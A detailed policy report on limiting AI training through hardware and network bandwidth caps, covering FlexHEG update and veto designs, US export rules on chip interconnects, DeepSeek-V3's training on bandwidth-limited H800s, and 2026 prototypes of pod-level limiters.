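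In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other parties could agree on a rule that slowed the chips or models that a particular state relied on. If ten parties had one vote each and seven votes were enough to pass a rule, up to three parties could be outvoted. Aarne and Petrie therefore concentrate on a version in which a few major states or blocs must all sign. The drawback is that the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the cap can be.

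Raising the cap is easy because owners will gladly install an update that allows them larger clusters, but lowering it is much harder. O'Gara and colleagues would have chips check the cap periodically and shut down links if it had fallen, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block notice of a lower cap. To counter this, a chip in the FlexHEG design would stop working unless it received a new license or update every three months or so. The owner could deliver it by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection. A lower cap could still take up to three months to apply everywhere.

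Expiry creates a new danger when the signatories disagree. If all of them must sign each update, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. A state that had secretly defeated the protections on its own chips would have a strong reason to refuse.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority, or even a single signatory, extend the current rules. But a state could abuse this too, by secretly extending the old cap for chips in a hidden data center after everyone had agreed to a lower one. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes that harder but brings back some of the risk of a shutdown. They also suggest storing the signing keys in devices that will not sign two conflicting versions of the rules.

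Chip owners worry that the signatories will use forced updates to impose ever more intrusive rules. The 2024 report therefore proposes that a chip always accept a return to one permanently approved version of the firmware, which would limit cluster size and do nothing else. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues compared this to a bill of rights, because an owner could run any computation on a small enough cluster, whatever the signatories decided.

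The guarantee works only if nobody can withdraw the fallback, so mistakes in its design would be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone found a security flaw in it, the signatories could not fix the flaw without the owners' cooperation. The signatories would also need that cooperation to lower the speed ceiling or the outside bandwidth. Limits that prevented dangerous training in one year might permit it a few years later, once developers had better algorithms or needed less communication. Since any owner could switch to the fallback at any time, the system could never restrict large-scale training more tightly than the fallback did.

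The FlexHEG papers had become more cautious by 2025. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could reliably block abusive updates by any other means. They conclude that the best protection for owners is probably to drop forced updates and use the chips mainly to verify what owners report. A chip could then prove that it belonged to a small cluster, but would not prevent its owner from building a large one. Other states would have to notice the missing proof and respond.

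## The US export limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth, 2022 to 2023

No government has required a Fixed Set or an adjustable cap. The closest thing to a trial of either is a US export rule that, from October 2022 to November 2023, let companies sell powerful AI chips to China without a license if the links on those chips were slow enough. Nvidia designed chips to fit the rule, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train one of the strongest models of 2024.

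Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a chip needed a license only if it reached both a processing threshold and a bandwidth threshold. The processing threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second met this threshold exactly. The bandwidth threshold was 600 GB/s of data to and from other chips, counting both directions together and excluding traffic to the chip's memory.

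Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, narrowly met both thresholds, with a processing score of 4,992 and an NVLink speed of 600 GB/s. The H100 was well above them, at about 15,800 and 900 GB/s. Exporters could apply for a license to sell such chips to China, but in most cases the bureau would refuse by default. The rule also covered any chip that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by using a software setting to slow down a full-speed chip.

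Under a separate part of the rule, an exporter who knew that chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer could need a license even for chips below the two thresholds. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and the volume is about that of a room 20 meters square and 3 meters high.) This limited cluster size, but it depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans, and nothing in the chips enforced it.

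### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting below either one. It chose to reduce chip-to-chip bandwidth. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink reduced from 600 to 400 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an account of DeepSeek's hardware by its engineers, reports that the H800 was an H100 with NVLink reduced from 900 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI. It did not change the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, which matter for AI training.

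The PCIe connection adds 128 GB/s, which brings the H800's total to 528 GB/s. That is 12% below the threshold.

The network between servers stayed at full speed. Each of DeepSeek's servers had eight H800s and eight 400 Gb/s network cards, so each GPU had 50 GB/s of network bandwidth in each direction, the same as in an ordinary H100 cluster. Zhao and colleagues say these cards compensate for the slower NVLink, but H100 servers normally have eight too.

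The export rule therefore slowed the links among the eight GPUs in a server but had no effect on the network that joins hundreds of servers into a cluster. The bureau used link speed to identify chips suited to large-scale computing, and a buyer could still connect as many H800s as before. A Fixed Set would instead limit the network between servers and leave the links within each server fast.

### The end of the link threshold

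A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its revision of October 2023 required a license for any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, whatever the speed of its links. That covered both the A800 and the H800. In its press release, the bureau said it removed "interconnect bandwidth" because of public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of how the first rule affected national security. In a reply to one commenter in the rule, the bureau said it had kept the link test, but this appears to be a mistake because the new thresholds do not include one.

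The bureau replaced the link test with one for performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the performance of a few large ones, a problem described by an official quoted in Export Compliance Daily. A limit on links might also have addressed this problem.

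The same document contains the request that led to the Fixed Set. The bureau was therefore dropping its limit on the speed of each chip's links while asking industry for a much tighter limit on the traffic leaving a group of chips.

Chinese buyers had already bought H800s by the time the US government blocked the chip. It had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

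### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data and a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training. The main training stage took 2.664 million of those hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. In the report's tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time.

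Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's model took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 405B. The whole run needed about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the total for Llama 405B. Most of that reduction came from the model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token, and had nothing to do with the links between chips. But this design sends a lot of data between chips, so DeepSeek also had to reorganize how its chips communicated.

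DeepSeek's engineers began by avoiding tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links. Zhao and colleagues attribute this choice to the reduced NVLink speed. Without tensor parallelism, each GPU has to hold larger pieces of the model, so the engineers needed to save memory. They stored some values at lower precision, discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, and moved a running average of the weights to the host processors' memory. They then divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

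Spreading the experts across GPUs creates traffic between servers. V3 has 256 experts per layer, four on each of the 64 GPUs, and sends each token to eight of these experts (one additional expert processes every token). If the eight experts are on eight different servers, the token's activations must cross the network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The sending GPU transmits one copy to each of those servers, and the GPU that receives it passes it over NVLink to the other GPUs there that hold the chosen experts. The limit is part of the model, because it restricts which combinations of experts the model can learn to use.

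DeepSeek also sent activations to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic. The results came back at 16 bits, so traffic over the round trip fell by a quarter.

Even so, communication between servers took about as long as computation, so a GPU that calculated first and then waited for data would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek avoided this with a scheduling method called DualPipe, in which each GPU alternates between two small batches of text, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. The GPU calculates with one batch while the activations or gradients of the other travel over the network. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces the time that GPUs spend waiting for their first input.

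Under this arrangement, each GPU must store two copies of its share of the weights, and up to 20 of its 132 processor cores handle communication instead of arithmetic during training. The pipeline still left the GPUs idle for about two seconds of a 19.9-second training step.

### The cost of the slower links

Zhao and colleagues report that V3's training achieved 39% to 44% of the H800's peak speed, depending on how they counted the operations. That is about what large training runs achieve on chips with full-speed links. The comparison is a little generous to V3, because Zhao and colleagues used the peak for 16-bit arithmetic, while V3 did most of its calculations with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s, so we don't know how much the bandwidth limit slowed training.

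The export limit probably had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. Each GPU had 160 GB/s of usable NVLink bandwidth and 50 GB/s of network bandwidth, so a server could pass each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts before NVLink became the bottleneck. V3 sent each token to at most four servers, which allowed about 13 experts, and it used eight. The reduced NVLink therefore had capacity to spare. The four-server limit and the overlapping of communication with computation mainly dealt with the network between servers, which would have been just as fast with H100s. Of V3's workarounds, only avoiding tensor parallelism was a direct response to the export rule.

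DeepSeek trained a leading model on slowed chips at ordinary efficiency, and the US government decided within a year that such chips were too useful to export. The simplest conclusion is that throttling does not work. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress that DeepSeek's parent company, a trading firm, had given it a strong base in computing infrastructure and technical talent. Other developers may not have had that advantage in 2024. They need it less now, because DeepSeek has published its methods and released its software for communication between a model's experts.

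But the throttle was too mild to test the idea behind a bandwidth cap. NVLink runs 2.25 times as fast on the H100 as on the H800, so even a program that only sent data over NVLink would take just 2.25 times as long on the H800. Real training would slow down much less, because it also spends time on arithmetic and on the network. A buyer could make up for the slowdown by buying more chips.

The government's Fixed Set example is far more severe. Its limit of 1 GB/s for 256 chips would reduce the bandwidth leaving the group by a factor of 12,800, and some treaty proposals go further. DeepSeek's methods could not have made up for a cut of that size. Sending each token to at most four servers instead of eight saves at most a factor of two. Overlapping communication with computation also saves at most a factor of two, and only while communication takes no longer than computation. On V3, the two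 already took about the same time. If the network between servers had been a thousand times slower, the same 54-day run would have taken roughly 150 years.

The case is therefore strong evidence against modest limits on the links inside a server, but only weak evidence about severe limits on the links between pods. DeepSeek changed its number formats, schedule and model structure to suit its hardware, so anyone who calculates a severe limit from the way developers train today will underestimate what they can do after a year of working under it.

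### Why the cluster stopped at 2,048 chips

DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints", but they do not name the rule. At the same efficiency, 16,384 GPUs could have trained V3 in a week, or a model requiring eight times as much computation in 54 days.

The explanation may be the halt in H800 sales or the supercomputer rule. The Institute for Progress considers DeepSeek's cluster "likely in breach" of that rule. It calculates that the rule allows a site fewer than about 2,700 H20s, a later and slower chip, which implies about 74 trillion operations per second per chip. That is the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened version of 32-bit arithmetic made for AI. In TF32, 2,048 H800s reach about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. In full 32-bit arithmetic,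 they reach 137 petaflops, which is below the limit. So whether DeepSeek broke the rule depends on which kind of arithmetic its definition of a supercomputer covers.

Either way, limits on how many chips DeepSeek could get or gather in one place seem to have held it back more than slow links between chips did. Its chief executive has said the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

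There is also some doubt about which chips DeepSeek had. US officials have accused it of evading the export controls, while Nvidia responded that DeepSeek obtained only H800s, according to Notebookcheck. In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). That accusation does not concern V3, but if DeepSeek used H100s as well as H800s for V3, the case would be even weaker evidence about the throttle.

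### Link speed in later US rules

Once the government stopped limiting link speed, Nvidia reduced processing power instead in its next chip for China. The H20 had the H100's full NVLink speed but less than a sixth of its processing power.

| Chip | NVLink in one direction | Processing score | Designed to comply with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 GB/s | 4,992 | – |
| A800 | 200 GB/s | 4,992 | October 2022 rule |
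| H100 | 450 GB/s | about 15,800 | – |
| H800 | 200 GB/s | about 15,800 | October 2022 rule |
| H20 | 450 GB/s | about 2,370 | October 2023 rule |

The H20 was slow for training, but the Institute for Progress estimated that it was 20% faster than the H100 at running finished models. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. This time Nvidia bore a large cost, recording a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

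Link speed was a criterion again, but a chip could now need a license without fast links. According to investingLive's summary of press reports, Intel told its Chinese clients that a chip needed a license if it reached any one of three thresholds: 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together. In 2022, a chip had to exceed both a link threshold and a processing threshold, so slowing the links had been enough to avoid the license requirement. The H20's memory runs at about 4,000 GB/s, so it would have needed a license even with no links. Its NVLink and PCIe connections total 1,028 GB/s counting both directions, which is slightly below the input and output threshold if that is counted the same way.

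The restriction on the H20 soon weakened. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July 2025 the government was signaling that it might allow sales. The government then also allowed sales of the H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes as well suited to large-scale training. The H200 has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, over six times the processing power of the H20.

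It is unclear whether the April 2025 thresholds still applied in late 2026, because the government had given them directly to companies instead of adding them to the published control. But the H200 policy abandoned the 2022 approach by letting China buy, under license, a chip as fast as the H800 at AI arithmetic and with more than twice its NVLink bandwidth.

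## A calculated limit: one megabit per second for 128 chips

The 1 GB/s limit in the US government's Fixed Set example was only an illustration. Scher and Thiergart appear to have published the first calculation of such a limit, in November 2024. They estimated how much data a pod must exchange with other pods to take part in a large training run, and how much it needs to answer users' questions. They chose a limit between the two estimates, 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction for a pod of 128 H100s. They call this "illustrative and hypothetical", and think setting a real limit would require extensive work with AI developers.

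### Gradients and text

Scher and Thiergart used Llama 405B as their example. Meta did most of the training on 16,384 H100s holding 128 copies of the model, so each copy occupied 128 chips. Scher and Thiergart used that number as the size of a pod. A pod of 128 chips is large enough to run the model efficiently, while a larger pod could do more training on its own.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
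|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the whole model | 405 billion weights × 2 bytes | about 812 GB |
| Gradient traffic of one pod | 812 GB every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
| Text entering one pod | 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits | 85 KB/s |
| Gradient traffic divided by text traffic | 131 GB/s ÷ 85 KB/s | 1.5 million |
| Gradient traffic with better training methods | 8.12 GB every 620 seconds | 13.1 MB/s |
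| Proposed cap | about a hundredth of 13.1 MB/s | 125 KB/s |

The gradient is exactly 810 GB, but the difference doesn't matter here. The whole cluster took 6.2 seconds for a training step of about 16.8 million tokens. Each pod has to exchange gradients within that time, which requires 131 GB/s in each direction.

For inference, the calculation starts from Meta's report that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 input tokens per second, and multiplies that by eight to get a figure for 128 GPUs. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, so the text leaving a pod takes up only 17 KB/s.

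The ratio of 1.5 million is so large because the gradient is as big as the model, however little text the pod has processed. In each step, a pod of 128 chips processed 131,072 tokens, which take up 278 KB, and then had to send 812 GB. An owner can reduce the ratio with low-communication training, which processes more text before each exchange.

### An allowance for better training methods

Scher and Thiergart assumed that a developer trying to evade the limit could compress each update by a factor of 100, exchange updates only once every 100 steps, and keep the chips calculating while the data traveled. The compression and less frequent exchanges together reduce the traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB/s.

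By this estimate, the 1 GB/s in the government's example is 76 times as much as a pod would need. A developer with these methods could train across many Fixed Set pods with hardly any slowdown from the limit. The cap of 125 KB/s is 8,000 times lower. It is about one and a half times the bandwidth that inference needs, and it slows training by a factor of about 105.

Multiplying the savings from compression and rare exchanges was a guess, because they came from separate experiments. One method compressed gradients by a factor of 117, but only in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The evidence for rare exchanges came mostly from very small models. A model with 150 million weights trained well with 500 steps between exchanges, but one with 1.1 billion did slightly worse than with normal training at 125 steps, and worse still at 500.

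Later work supports the guess on compression, which no longer looks generous. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Its developers used a DiLoCo-type method and compressed the updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, though the model is less than a fifth the size of Llama 405B.

Rahman also built a simulator to estimate the cost of evading rules on large training runs by spreading the training across many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. The hardware needed to reach 10^25 operations within about two years would cost $13 million if each site had a 1 Gb/s connection, $31 million at 100 Mb/s, $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. These sites are much smaller than a 128-chip pod, so the figures don't apply directly to pods, but they suggest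 that a cap has to be far below ordinary internet speeds to make much difference.

Rahman thinks bandwidth caps are ineffective because an evader can buy a faster internet connection. That is a good objection when the sites are hidden, but Scher and Thiergart consider the case where inspectors know the data center's location and can check the cables leaving each pod.

Even there, such a low cap is easy to bypass by radio. A 5G phone can send about 500 Mb/s, or 62.5 MB/s, nearly five times the 13.1 MB/s that low-communication training would need. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

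### The effect on a training run

At 125 KB/s, a compressed update of 8.12 GB takes 18 hours to leave the pod. The 100 training steps before it take about ten minutes. If the chips wait for each exchange, 16,384 H100s do about as much work as 156 would without the cap. The 128 pods are therefore hardly faster than a single 128-chip pod, and training Llama 405B would take almost 20 years instead of 68 days.

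But the slowdown factor stays the same as the owner adds pods, because each pod sends the same amount of data. By the same calculation, 100,000 H100s would do the work of about 950. They could reach 10^24 operations in a month, but 10^26 would take more than eight years. These figures slightly overstate what the owner could do, because combining updates from hundreds of copies makes training less efficient.

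Separate limits for incoming and outgoing data would be stricter without slowing text inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest this but do not give figures. Outgoing text needs only 17 KB/s, so an outgoing limit of 25 KB/s would leave the same margin as the proposed cap but slow training by a factor of more than 500.

Both calculations concern data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart also estimate, more briefly, that training with pipeline parallelism across pods would be far too slow under the cap.

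### Inference has outgrown the cap

The least reliable number in the calculation is the 85 KB/s for inference. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated it from 16 GPUs to 128, and they acknowledge that this is a major source of error because larger groups of chips often process more text per chip.

They compared the proposed cap with the rate at which a pod read text during training, 45 KB/s, and found that reassuring. But training includes the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A pod that did only forward passes could read text about three times as fast, at roughly 135 KB/s, which is slightly above the cap.

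Newer models exceed the proposed cap by much more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeated the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), a project that Scher supervised. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model the same size as V3, so it processes text much faster than Llama 405B. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, compared with about 310 in the Llama estimate. At that rate, with two bytes per token, a pod of 72 GPUs needs 1.4 MB/s, which is 11 times the cap.

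Training traffic has grown much less. R1's gradient is 1,342 GB, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a step of roughly ten seconds, which gives 134 GB/s in each direction. With the same allowance for better methods, that falls to 13.4 MB/s. Low-communication training needed about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference for Llama 405B, but needs only about nine times as much for R1. A cap that let the pod serve R1 to users at full speed would therefore slow training only about ninefold.

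Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s. Owners could negotiate a higher limit if their inference needed it. The top of the default range, 10 Mb/s, equals 1.25 MB/s, which is slightly less than their estimate for R1.

Compressing the text could restore most of the gap. Scher and Thiergart expect tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, but they left this out of their calculation to provide an extra margin. At one bit per token, R1's traffic would fall from 1.4 MB/s to about 90 KB/s, back below the original cap. Such compression now looks necessary for a hundredfold slowdown.

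It would help less with images and video, which the original calculation ignores. Scher and Thiergart accept that the cap might prevent pods from generating them. They suggest restricting most pods to text and using a few, under closer supervision, for everything else. Alternatively, they suggest capping only the data that leaves a pod, so that users could still send in pictures.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design proposal from the company Lucid Computing, estimates that a rack of 72 newer GPUs would take in about 1.8 MB/s of text, but 30 to 60 MB/s if users sent mostly images. An AI model produced these estimates, so they deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, legitimate image traffic exceeds the 13.1 MB/s that low-communication training would need, so any limit on incoming data high enough to allow the images would also allow the training.

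Lucid Computing proposes 1 Gb/s per rack, 1,000 times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart would allow a larger pod. The cap can be this loose because the company wants to stop only the training of models too large to fit in one rack. A run the size of Llama 405B, with better training methods, would need about a tenth of that bandwidth.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that quantitative analysis of bandwidth thresholds that leave room for high-performance computing "remains absent from the literature". The claim would be wrong about bandwidth thresholds in general, since Scher and Thiergart had published an analysis 17 months earlier, which Ansari does not cite. It is more accurate about high-performance computing, because Scher and Thiergart calculated only the needs of text inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they did not test other uses of the chips, such as weather simulation.

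### Loading a model through the cap

A pod has to load a model before running it, and at 125 KB/s, loading Llama 405B would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally gives the pod its normal bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours.

They leave the details to later work, but the slowdown depends heavily on how long these windows last. During an hour-long window, all the pods could train together as an ordinary cluster, and loading the model over the normal network would take only seconds. The owner would have full speed for one hour in 48, so training would slow by a factor of at most 48 instead of 100. Even a 29-minute window would allow a hundredth of full speed, as much as the cap is supposed to allow.

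Inspectors could also open each pod's window at a different time, so that the pods could never train together at full speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading the model onto a server the inspectors trust, which would check that the model was permitted before passing it on. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction. A window open only to incoming data would let a pod receive a new model but not send out its updates any faster.

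### Nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges

Even if the window opens for only a few seconds in both directions, the pods can exchange one full set of updates. With a window every 48 hours and a training step of 6.2 seconds, each pod would train alone for nearly 28,000 steps and process 3.7 billion tokens between exchanges. A 68-day run would include about 34 exchanges.

The window is a large concession to an owner who cannot compress updates, because sending a full update through the cap would take 75 days. It adds little for an owner who can compress updates by a factor of 100, since a compressed update gets through in 18 hours, or about 10,500 steps.

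The claim of a hundredfold slowdown assumes that the owner exchanges updates every 100 steps and leaves the chips idle while the data crosses the boundary. The owner could instead keep the chips training for 10,500 or 28,000 steps between exchanges and accept a worse model. How well the cap works would then depend on how much worse the model is.

The experiments so far give only a rough idea. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that models generally get worse as the interval between exchanges grows, but that larger models degrade less. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the damage to the copies drifting apart. The longer each copy trains alone, the less the average of the copies' changes resembles the update that closely synchronized training would have produced.

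Rahman turns such results into a formula. For a model with 250 billion weights, the share of computation wasted is about 0.05 times the base-10 logarithm of the number of steps between exchanges, or about 9% for 50 steps and 22% for 28,000. If the formula held at 28,000 steps, the cap would be nearly useless, because the owner would lose only that 22%, plus a separate loss from averaging many copies.

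The formula probably does not hold that far. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights. For a run of 930,000 steps, about the length of Llama 405B's training, the formula implies a loss of only 30% if the copies exchanged updates once, at the end. With 128 copies, each would have seen less than 1% of the training data by then, so a loss that small is hard to believe. The longest interval in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite is 500 steps. Until someone tests intervals of 10,000 steps or more on a large model, it is best to treat a factor of 100 as the most the cap would slow training with these methods.

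The windows could matter more for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that the cap would not restrict training that consisted mainly of generating text to learn from. By their figures, a thousand pods could write about 700 billion tokens a day and stay well below the cap. One pod could then train on the best of this text and send the improved model to the others in the next window.

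### A limit that its owner can undo

Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the network equipment, where random inspections and security cameras could confirm the position of each switch. They think this could be ready in less than two years. A regulator could also change the limit without replacing any chips. The figures for R1 show why that is useful. If manufacturers had built a limit of 125 KB/s into chips in 2024, the chips' owners would have had to compress their text heavily or run newer models at a fraction of their speed.

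However, the owner can remove the limit just as easily. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the United States, which left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after its domestic priorities changed. A state with 100,000 H100s that left an AI treaty could reach 10^26 operations in about a month, so the other parties would have roughly that long to respond.

A limit built into the chips would stay in force after a state left the agreement. To escape it, the state would have to break the protections or obtain other chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the limit would hold for decades, because a determined state could eventually make its own unrestricted chips. But the limit could add years to the warning time.

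It would also make the treaty harder to join. A state's own chips would stay restricted for as long as it used them, even if it later found that another party had been cheating. Scher and Thiergart therefore count the easy exit from network limits as an advantage as well as a weakness. For a first agreement between rivals, the reversible version seems more realistic, provided inspectors would notice a change within days and the other parties had already decided how to respond.

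## Limits in switches and network adapters: the 2026 prototypes

Scher and Thiergart proposed putting a bandwidth cap in the data center's network equipment but did not build one. Two groups worked on prototypes in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured network traffic during training and inference on four GPUs and looked for a limit that would separate training from inference. An engineering company built a limiter out of network cards that have their own processors. How far another government could rely on either prototype depends mostly on where the limiter is installed and who has access to it.

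### Four places for a limiter

| Place | Traffic it can limit | Who normally controls it | How inspectors can check it | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable or manual switch | Everything on that line | Anyone with access to the room | By eye, with seals and cameras | A new cable, or a second network |
| Data-center switch | The total on each port | The operator, remotely | By reading its settings and testing the line's speed | A changed setting, or a cable that skips the switch |
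| Network card | One server's network traffic | The operator or cloud provider | By attestation of its firmware, and seals | A replacement card or an extra one |
| Pod's uplink | Everything between the pod and the rest of the building | Possibly the inspectors themselves | By speed tests and seals | A hidden second exit |

The simplest measure is to replace the fast cables between racks with connections at internet speed, for example 100 MB/s. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes this as feasible with a year's notice. The change requires no software, and an inspector can confirm it by looking.

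But the general-purpose network would remain, and in Meta's cluster it would give 72 GPUs a combined 1,800 GB/s. Even 100 MB/s is over seven times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart thought a 128-chip pod would need for low-communication training.

Unplugging cables therefore has to be combined with a limit on the connections that remain. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes simple devices on the cables to confirm that each rack stays below 100 KB/s. It bases this limit on Google, which processed 480 trillion tokens a month and had roughly three million H100 equivalents. That is about 6,200 tokens, or 20 KB, per second for a rack of 100 chips. (The document mistakenly prints 12 billion tokens per second, but the 20 KB/s is about right.) The average includes chips that were training or idle, so a rack that only ran models could need far more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin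 estimated 1.4 MB/s for DeepSeek-R1 on 72 GPUs.

Data-center switches would need no new hardware, because they can already limit the rate on each port. But the operator's staff manage them remotely and could lift the limit on thousands of ports with one command. Inspectors would have to trust the settings the switch reports or keep testing the lines. A switch also can't limit traffic on a cable that runs directly from one server to another.

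### Network cards with their own processors

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for FlexHEG's secure processor because data sent to other servers passes through it. Another company could make the card without the chip maker's help, and owners could add it to accelerators they already have. That would matter for countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest chips and so would not get protections built into those chips.

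A part added later is also easier to remove. The owner could pull out the special card and plug in an ordinary one, and the GPU would work as before. Petrie and Aarne suggest also retrofitting a secure enclosure. If the purpose is only to verify what the owner has done, the enclosure has to show signs of tampering. If the owner is making a promise about the future, the enclosure must also be able to disable the accelerator. The cards would also need protection from tampering between the factory and installation.

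Amazon's cloud business has used a similar arrangement since 2017. Its Nitro cards handle each server's network and storage traffic and enforce the bandwidth limit for the type of machine a customer rents. A customer who controls all the software on the rented machine still can't change that limit. But Amazon owns the cards, the servers and the building, and its customers never touch them, whereas under a treaty the card would have to restrain the party that owns the building.

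A card of this kind, called a data processing unit (DPU), has its own processor cores and memory and runs its own software. In NVIDIA's Rubin racks, the DPU also controls the separate adapters for the training network. NVIDIA says this gives one device control of all network traffic in and out of a compute tray, a shelf of the rack that holds four GPUs and their host processors. The design is meant for cloud providers, who run their own software on the DPU. If the DPU were used for a treaty, the inspecting side would need some control over that software.

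This control does not extend to NVLink, which connects all 72 GPUs in the rack's 18 trays. A cap on every tray would therefore turn the rack into a pod. The owner could split a gradient into 18 pieces over NVLink and send them out through all the trays at once, so the rack's limit is the sum of the trays' limits. Holding the rack to 1.4 MB/s would mean capping each tray at about 78 KB/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, built a working prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays. They give no speeds or slowdown factors for it. The prototype is evidence that a DPU can keep a tray within a limit, but not that the limit would hold if the owner attacked the card.

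Limiting traffic takes a DPU much less work than recording it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether hardware could compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of every packet on a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) link. Inspectors could later use the fingerprints to check whether the data an owner showed them matched what had crossed the link. On an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU, the rate leveled off at 162 Gb/s (20 GB/s) because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. An ordinary server with 32 processor cores kept up with large packets at full speed, but a data center would need one such server for every link.

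A cap only requires the card to count bytes and hold packets back. A cap would also make traffic much easier to record. A link limited to 1 MB/s carries one 20,000th of what the BlueField-3 could fingerprint, and a full copy of a day's traffic would take up 86 GB instead of 4.3 million GB. An inspector worried about what the owner sends, as well as how much, could then have all of it stored.

### The edge of the pod

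Lucid Computing would put the limiter at the pod's connection to the rest of the building. One device can then measure the whole pod's traffic, which no single chip in a Fixed Set could do. The measurement also doesn't depend on the chips or network cards inside the pod.

Each side could also build its own limiter and connect the two in series. All traffic would pass through both, so neither side could loosen the limit alone. Either side could still cut the pod off completely, by accident or on purpose, and an owner would probably insist on a quick way to replace a faulty device.

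Moving the device out to the edge of the whole data center would save a lot of equipment. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that recording devices can go at either level. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the outer edge that fingerprints all traffic and sends the fingerprints to the inspectors. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber between two paths, lets the owner check that the device sends the inspectors nothing else. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

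If the device sat at the outer edge of the building's network, it could catch an owner who exported the results of a secret job. It would not slow the job, because 100,000 chips inside the building could still train together at full speed. Limiting cluster size requires a limiter for every pod, or 782 limiters for 100,000 chips in pods of 128.

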